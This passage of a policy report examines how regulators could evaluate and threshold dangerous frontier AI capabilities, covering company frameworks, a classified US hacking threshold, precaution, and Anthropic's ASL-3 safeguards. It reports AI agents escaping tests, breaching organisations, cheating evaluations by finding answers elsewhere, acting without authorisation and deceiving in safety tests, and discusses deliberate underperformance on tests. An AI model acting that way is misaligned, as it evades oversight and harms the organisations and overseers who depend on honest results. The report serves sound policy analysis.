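Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). In August, OpenAI disclosed that two more models had escaped tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents in an AI Security Institute evaluation also took unauthorised actions online.

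These incidents show that testing can cause harm. Testers have to contain a model before they know what it can do, and the containment has to hold against the ability they want to measure. Drawing out more of a model's ability makes containment harder. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. A regulator that requires demanding tests should also require strong containment, live monitoring and a way to stop the model quickly.

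A test score is also meaningless if the model finds the answers elsewhere, because it could get full marks without solving any of the problems. In OpenAI's case, the way the models cheated revealed more about their hacking ability than the score could have. It also showed that models could break into at least one real organisation, which the AI Security Institute's undefended simulations could not establish.

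Testing before release would not have caught every model involved. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What outsiders can check

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current evaluation methods do not reliably identify dangerous abilities before release. They also warn against being too reassured by red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and search for weaknesses. A red team can adapt to the model during testing, but its results depend on who takes part, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make, so the risk may still be high even if the team finds nothing.

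An outside evaluator has the additional problem of depending on the developer for access.

| What the evaluator receives | What it can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The same access as a customer | What an ordinary user can do, and how well the safeguards resist attack | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version with fewer safeguards, and time to add tools | Something closer to the model's full ability | The effect of further training, and what the model learned from |
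| The parameters, training records and internal test results | Whether further training adds abilities, and whether the developer's account is accurate | Dangers that nobody has thought to test for |

Evaluators often get less information and access than they need. Developers rarely disclose their training data or all the safety problems they found, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal models more capable than their public ones. Even when outsiders get access, the public may learn little. Newsroom America describes METR's November 2026 study of AI progress at Anthropic as heavily redacted.

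Government institutes can work on subjects that are too sensitive for most outside researchers. The AI Security Institute shares its findings on chemical and biological dangers with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). In that project, the institute tested whether agents could recreate specialised biology tools whose makers had published only some of the details. If agents can do this, keeping such tools private offers less protection.

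The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself, as Stan reports. But its evaluation team is too small to repeat every test, so the Commission will have to rely on developers' results for most models and check a few closely.

### Reading a result

A regulator can use a test result to update its estimate of how likely a model is to have a dangerous ability. Suppose it thinks beforehand that the chance is 10%. The model passes if testers don't find the ability and fails if they do. If the test catches 80% of models that have the ability, and wrongly fails 5% of those that don't, the chance after a pass is:

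(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

The result depends heavily on how good the test is.

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

A pass on a weak test hardly changes the estimate. Testers seldom know what share of dangerous models their test would catch, and the share could be much lower than they think if elicitation is weak or the model recognises the test. Several passes add little if all the tests share the same weakness. A pass means that the testers did not find the ability with a stated amount of effort, and a regulator should ask what that effort was. Even after a pass on the best test in the table, the chance is still 2.3%, well above the 0.25% at which a $5 million examination was worth its cost in the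 earlier example.

A fail, meaning that the model completed the dangerous task, is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because weak elicitation can't explain success on a difficult task. The regulator should still check that the model did not cheat or learn the answers in training, ideally by repeating the test with new tasks. A confirmed fail establishes that the model has the ability, but not how much harm will follow, which also depends on the safeguards, who has access and what else an attacker would need.

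When a trial's result is unclear, the regulator should consider the full range of effects that the evidence allows. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't rule out that the models helped novices. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and if the true effect were at the top of the confidence interval, about 17% of people with models could complete the core tasks. If that would be too dangerous, the regulator can ask for temporary safeguards and a larger trial. If it would be tolerable, the result is reassuring even though it isn't statistically significant, but only about models from mid-2025.

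## Can dangerous capability replace size as the legal trigger?

A law could apply its duties to models that testers have found dangerous, instead of models that took a lot of compute to train. Some AI companies already do this partly. They have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. In June 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to set a capability threshold for hacking.

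### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify the models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds determine when a developer has to add safeguards or pause, and risk thresholds state how likely and how severe a harm society will accept.

Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that prevents a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

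Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind because they address harm directly, while compute and capability are only proxies for it. Risk thresholds also let a regulator measure the risks of hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. And a company that has set its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

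A regulator can use a risk threshold to work out where a capability threshold should be. Suppose it will accept at most $1 billion a year in extra harm from a model that helps with one type of cyberattack. Criminals attempt the attack 10,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. If the model raised the success rate to 10%, the extra harm would be:

10,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) × $2 million = $1 billion

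The capability threshold would then be the test score that corresponds to a 10% success rate. But if there were really 50,000 attempts a year, the model would reach the limit at a success rate of only 6%.

Real estimates are much less certain than this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies a similar formula to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. Its central estimate is that letting anyone use the model through an API would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. That figure is proportional to the estimated worldwide cost of cybercrime, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This uncertainty alone would put the extra harm between $14 billion and $136 billion. The researchers also chose the number of attacks and their success rates by judgement, and left out any benefit to defenders.

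They did not try to estimate a figure for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody has data on how often people attempt them, how often attempts succeed or how many people would die.

Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

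### What the companies have promised

The table summarises the thresholds of three leading companies. It draws on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Google DeepMind wording comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which reports version 3.0 of the company's framework (September 2025).

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
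|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | No separate threshold |
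| Hacking | No threshold | "High": automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Advanced hacking | No threshold | "Critical": attacks many well-protected critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold |
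| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | "High": is worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher. "Critical": fully automates AI research | Substantially accelerates AI progress |

These thresholds also trigger different requirements. At OpenAI's High level, the company must have safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires it to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

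Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower set of thresholds for some dangers, so that the company can respond to significant risks before they become severe. When a model crosses a threshold for misuse, the company decides whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Among other things, it considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, in which case releasing its own would probably add little risk. This is logical for a single release, but it lets one careless company lower the standard for the rest.

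Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if no other developer does. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

The companies also reserve their thresholds for very large harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching the level of harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent.

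In April 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies set different requirements for two models with similar hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos was better, but both models could clearly complete the attack. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its policy, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold, so it required nothing, and the company restricted Mythos by choice.

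Anthropic did not break its own rules by lacking a hacking threshold, and California's SB 53 would not have changed that. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing an industry-wide threshold.

### Where a common threshold is possible

The three companies agree most closely about known biological weapons. All describe a model that substantially helps people with limited expertise or resources, but they have no agreed way to measure that help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds no biology test that covers the whole process of making and using a weapon, that several organisations have validated, and that today's models have not already mastered.

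Hacking is easier to measure. The paper proposes that every company add safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack at all, using a fixed set of tools and a budget of 100 million tokens. The budget matters because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore keep a model below the threshold by testing it with a smaller budget.

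To avoid acting on a lucky result, the proposal requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But under the standard method the paper names, one success puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. A stricter rule could require, say, three successes in 20 attempts.

For automated AI research, the proposed common threshold is a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. It comes from comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, for "several months", allows a new generation of models to be developed in a fifth of the time. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before.

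If "several months" means three, OpenAI's definition requires 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in 3 months, and Anthropic's requires 24 months' worth in 12 months. Both require 12 months' more progress than usual, but OpenAI's is harder to meet because the extra progress has to come in a quarter of the time. The paper therefore uses OpenAI's version as the minimum that all three companies already accept. Google DeepMind's wording fits because it doesn't say how much acceleration is "substantial".

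A common minimum is a weak threshold. If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there for years, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but never the common one.

Measuring the acceleration takes three steps:

1. Turn the scores on tests with several years of results into a measure of AI progress.
2. Estimate how fast that measure normally rises.
3. Check whether a new model has broken the trend.

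Suppose an index of test scores rose by 8 points a year, or 2 points every three months, during the baseline period. A model would cross the threshold if it caused a rise of 10 points in three months. If analysts chose a different baseline period, in which the index rose by 12 points a year, the threshold would be 15 points. The choice of baseline made a large difference when Anthropic measured the trend before Mythos.

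Someone would also have to show that the model caused the acceleration, since a company can speed up its research by buying more chips or hiring more people. By the time three months of data confirmed that a model had crossed the threshold, developers would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. A regulator would need an earlier indicator, such as the share of research tasks that models complete without help. OpenAI's definition includes one, because a "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also be Critical, even if progress had not yet accelerated.

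### Several tests and a reference model

The EU needs a different kind of capability threshold, because systemic risk under the AI Act depends on whether a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it is. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a way to test a model's capability directly. The study, written for the Commission's research service, does not represent the Commission's position.

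Under one proposal, each model would take several tests of general ability. The suggested tests include exam questions, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. A regulator would combine the scores into one number and compare it with a reference model's score. The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference but would leave the actual choice to the authorities.

The weight of each test comes from principal components analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. It finds the weighted total that best captures how models differ across all the tests. A test usually gets more weight if its scores rise and fall with those of the other tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated the method with four tests and over 30 models.

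For example, suppose many models have taken tests in science, mathematics and programming, and their scores vary equally widely on each. The correlation between science and mathematics scores is 0.9, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect step. Programming scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others. Principal components analysis then gives weights of about 0.35 for science, 0.35 for mathematics and 0.30 for programming. The weighted total captures about 80% of the variation in the scores.

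| Model | Science | Mathematics | Programming | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 60% | 80% | 62.5 |
| Model A | 64% | 70% | 60% | 64.9 |
| Model B | 42% | 52% | 95% | 61.4 |

Model A's total is 0.35 × 64 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.30 × 60 = 64.9, which is higher than the reference model's, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities. Model B would not, although it is by far the best at programming and may be the best at finding software flaws. The method measures how advanced a model is overall, as the AI Act requires, not how dangerous it is.

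To save work, the regulator could start with a few of the tests and exclude any model that did badly on them. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend updating the tests and the reference model every six months. If the reference model never changed, the index would cover more and more ordinary models as AI improved. If the regulator always used the latest model as the reference, older models would drop out of the rules without becoming any safer, as they would under a moving compute threshold.

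A developer could also make its model do badly on tests on purpose. The study therefore includes measures against this and suggests that regulators might keep some tests private.

### A classified threshold for hacking

The US government has gone further and made a dangerous ability the trigger. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models", a definition that doesn't depend on training compute.

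The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process and design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners.

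The order treats covered models as both dangerous and useful to defenders. It directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order does not penalize developers that ignore the framework, and it rules out using this part of the order to create a licensing or permit requirement. It also doesn't require the government to publish the framework's terms, the threshold or the names of the models that cross it. On 7 August, six days after the deadline, OpenAI announced that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, a model with strong hacking skills, but did not say whether the NSA considered Astra covered.

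There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A realistic hacking test may contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, or teach a model to fail them. The NSA may know attack methods that it can't discuss in public, and a secret test can include them.

But secrecy makes the threshold hard to trust. A developer can't plan for a threshold it doesn't know, although the order lets the government share assessments with developers. Outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is too high, or whether officials favor some companies when they apply it. The NSA also has a possible conflict of interest, because it uses software flaws to spy on foreign governments and might benefit from early access to a model that finds them.

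The government could keep the test tasks secret and still publish more than the order requires. It could describe in general terms what a covered model can do, release some retired tasks, and report how many models it has tested and how many crossed the threshold. Independent experts with security clearance could check what stays secret. Secrecy is easier to accept while the scheme is voluntary. If a secret test could block a company from releasing a product, the company would have a strong claim to see the evidence and to appeal.

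### The weaknesses of a capability trigger

A capability threshold can't apply until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may have handled a dangerous model without enough protection. This seems to have happened with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent tests meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which implies that some of that work had been done with weaker security.

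Developers can reduce this problem by testing unfinished versions and acting before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. These give less warning when abilities improve quickly between tests.

The developer usually runs the tests and judges the results. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of these people work for or oversee a company that earns money by releasing models. Outsiders would also struggle to check some of the judgements, such as whether help for a novice is "meaningful".

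Companies can rewrite the definitions too. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced its unconditional commitment to keep risk acceptable with separate lists of its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. It also dropped hacking as a category, which an earlier version had called a possible serious risk without setting a threshold. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic allowed widespread internal use of Mythos. A regulator would want Anthropic to explain the timing, though it may be a coincidence.

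Some rewriting of thresholds is reasonable. In April 2026 Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covered models that "significantly help" moderately well-resourced teams. The company said that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally, and that the wording did not match the danger it had in mind. By July it had narrowed the definition to require that a model replace rare experts. The new wording is clearer, but it also excludes models that the old wording might have covered, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company making such a change is correcting a mistake or avoiding a duty.

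The same question arose with Astra. On 18 August, while OpenAI was still assessing the model, it said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added, including stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring of everything the model does.

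The threshold led OpenAI to disclose the danger, pause some work and strengthen its security. But the 2025 framework had left the safeguards for a Critical model to be decided later, so the company chose them when it already had a model it wanted to release. No outside body had to agree that they were sufficient.

A threshold also covers only dangers that someone has thought of and can measure. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that tests can measure it. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, such as changing people's beliefs on a large scale, but OpenAI does not. A model that developed an ability on nobody's list would cross no threshold, however dangerous the ability was.

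### Using compute and capability together

Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also do, and then using capability to determine what happens next. The developer of a large model would have to notify the regulator and protect the model from theft before anyone had tested it.

This deals with the lack of a finished model, but it still misses small models with dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-R1 was well below the EU's compute threshold, so a law that worked only in this way would never have required its developer to test it. An index like the one proposed to the EU could help. Its ordinary tests are much cheaper than a trial with people, and a regulator could run them on any model it can use. If a small model scored as high as the reference model, its developer would have to run the full tests for dangerous abilities. The regulator would still need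 separate hacking and biology tests for specialized models like Model B.

The law would also have to prevent developers from controlling the definitions. A public body could set a minimum threshold for each danger and let companies adopt stricter ones. If a company wanted to relax one of its own thresholds, the law could require it to give notice, explain the change, and keep applying the old threshold to any model it was already testing. Outside evaluators could repeat the most important tests.

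These changes would make capability a workable trigger for safeguards against hacking, where good tests exist. It is less ready for biological weapons, because the tests don't cover the whole process, or for automated AI research, where the proposed measure would confirm the danger only months after it began. For dangers nobody has identified, compute remains the more useful trigger, because a regulator can require broad testing and incident reports for the largest models without knowing what it is looking for.

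## Should a regulator act before there is evidence of danger?

Capability tests can leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, and a better study may take a year or more. A regulator that waits for the results accepts whatever harm the model does in the meantime, but acting at once may impose burdens to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described an early form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't predict its effects on society. By the time they discover the bad effects, it has often become part of "the whole economics and social fabric" and is very hard to control (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use were still easy to change in 1908, when nobody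 could foresee the air pollution. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control also gets harder for a political reason, because groups with an interest in the technology grow up around it and resist.

General-purpose AI has spread quickly enough to make this a serious worry. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer.

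Writers on AI policy now more often speak of an "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues describe it, acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The evidence dilemma differs a little from Collingridge's because it includes the harm done during the wait as well as the loss of control afterwards. It also includes the risk that rules become hard to change, as the American size threshold for banks did.

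Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended choosing options that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be mistakes.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this version, which rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much to spend on precautions.

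Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, governments should restrict any activity that might cause harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to this. It calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

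The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die for lack of it. Similarly, the strong version would forbid releasing an AI model that finds software flaws, because criminals could use it, and would also forbid withholding it, because defenders would then leave flaws unrepaired. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

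Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. If nobody can estimate the probabilities and one option could end in disaster, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this doesn't mean giving up too much. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) likewise limits the rule to cases where people lose little they care about by following it.

The mere possibility of catastrophe justifies restricting AI only if the restriction could not itself lead to catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to help stop the next pandemic can argue that delay could be catastrophic. Daniel Steel replies to this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution has to pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to stop a model, it is also enough to stop the restriction, so the regulator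 needs to ask for stronger evidence of both dangers.

Other defenders of precaution stress irreversible losses, which a regulator can't undo after learning from the mistake. A company can release a model two months late, but it can't take back parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. The size of the loss still matters because, as Sunstein points out, almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, including the death of a patient who waited for a drug.

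### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Acting now costs 10, in whatever unit the regulator uses, and removes the danger completely. Waiting a year reveals whether the danger is real, and the regulator then pays the 10 only if it is. If L is the harm that a real danger would do during that year, the average costs are:

acting now = 10

waiting = 0.1 × (10 + L)

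Waiting is better only if L is below 90. If L is 50, waiting costs 6 on average, and if L is 200 it costs 21. For any cost of acting C and probability of danger p, waiting is better if:

L < C × (1 − p) / p

Waiting is less attractive when harm is irreversible. Suppose again that L is 50, but that by the end of the year the model's parameters are public and the regulator can no longer stop the harm. If the harm continues at 50 a year for two more years, the expected harm from waiting is 0.1 × 150 = 15, and the regulator should act now.

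An irreversible precaution has the opposite effect. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has value. Their example was projects that destroy a natural area, but a law that nobody can repeal is similar. But if the regulator can drop a precaution after a year and save 6 of the 10, acting now costs 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6 on average, and waiting is better only if L is below 36.

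The quality of the evidence matters just as much. Suppose the year's study finds only 80% of real dangers, and that any danger it misses goes on to cause a further loss of 200. Then:

waiting = 0.1 × (L + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200) = 4.8 + 0.1 × L

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the year's loss is below |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 990 |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 10 |
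| Dropping the precaution after a year saves 6 of the 10 | 36 |
| The study raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless models | 72 |
| The study misses 20% of real dangers | 52 |
| The study misses 40% of real dangers | 14 |
| The study misses 50% of real dangers | Never |

If a study misses half of real dangers, the chance of danger after a reassuring result is still slightly more than 5%. With a possible loss of 200, the expected loss from not acting is then slightly more than the loss of 10 from acting. The regulator would act whatever the study found, so it gains nothing by waiting. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was more likely than not to miss even a doubling of the odds of success, so on this example's figures it would not have been worth waiting for.

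The calculation also needs a rough probability of danger, which nobody has for rare disasters. Raising that probability from 1% to 50% lowers the limit from 990 to 10.

### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a similar decision in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the requirement also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that level of capability, so a model with inconclusive test results needed the safeguards too.

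The evidence was mixed. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

Anthropic had also run trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people who used Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than people who had only the internet. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants, an earlier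 version of Claude had given no visible advantage.

Anthropic applied the safeguards without concluding that the model needed them. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," its co-founder Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, repeated help with a weapons project and did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It also monitored use, paid people who found ways around the classifiers, and exempted organisations it had vetted.

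Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's parameters from theft. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. This works because the parameters are a very large file. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, giving the company that long to notice.

### What the precaution cost

Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only "moderate" computation. The clearest figures come from its research on the first generation of classifiers, not from the Opus 4 launch. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

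Later versions needed less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which simple classifiers screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The system used a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that examined every answer in the context of its whole conversation, and it refused about 1 in 2,000 requests in real use. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) described the burden of ASL-3 on the company as reasonable, but warned that one company might not be able to put in place safeguards for more capable models by itself.

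These figures leave out the burden on biologists whose legitimate questions the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s Biology Safeguards*, which covers a later model, gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that flags every question about toxins could slow that sort of research.

### What later evidence showed

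A year and a half later, it is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 with its classifiers off among the models tested, found no clear effect on the main result. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons.

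The trial also showed that more than half of the people who had only the internet could grow cells, a skill experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. This gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's warning in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that relying on hands-on skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security. But most participants in both groups failed the complete set of tasks, so practical difficulty still provided some protection.

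Evidence from computer-based tasks was less reassuring. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Models gave no advantage on one long virology test. The researchers suspect this was because everyone had been given the key scientific paper and didn't need help finding it.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). This doesn't settle whether Opus 4 needed the 2025 safeguards, because they were mainly meant to stop novices. Anthropic also said it could not give the same assurance about its current models. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the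 threshold for helping novices. Anthropic therefore probably needed the safeguards less than a year after the Opus 4 decision, and by then it had practice in running them.

A regulator that requires an early precaution also has to check that the developer has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The gap covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

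The decision still looks reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May 2025. The possible loss was enormous, the safeguards were a moderate burden, and the company could remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons. Quick tests could not settle whether the risk was low or high, and more powerful models were available by the time longer studies finished.

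In that zone, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer can release a model without extra safeguards if a regulator must first prove that the model is dangerous, but not if the developer must first prove that it is safe. Anthropic had put the burden on itself, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

### Relying on existing law and resilience

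Some experts would leave the burden of proof mostly on those who want new restrictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new tools. If so, people will have time to notice and correct problems.

They also argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email could come from a shop or a fraudster, so an email filter may be a better defence than a restriction on the model. They favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand harm whichever forecast proves right. One such measure, which Anthropic supports, is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

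Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting advanced AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. They still want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research, collecting incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would by default apply existing laws to AI in each industry. Liability law, which makes those who cause harm pay for it, suits this approach because nobody has to forecast what a model will do. Lorica sees two difficulties. When a product built on a model causes harm, it is hard to tell the model developer's mistakes from those of the company that built the product. Insurers, who might otherwise press developers to be careful, also have little past data for setting prices.

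Liability is also less effective when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage bears at most a tenth of the cost.

This view is most convincing for harms that are frequent, limited and repairable, because people learn from each case. It is weaker for a rare disaster, and its timetable may be wrong for some abilities even if it is right for the economy as a whole. Resilience can also depend on precautions at the level of the model. Defenders were able to use Claude Mythos Preview to repair thousands of flaws before criminals had it only because Anthropic had restricted access.

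### Trust but verify

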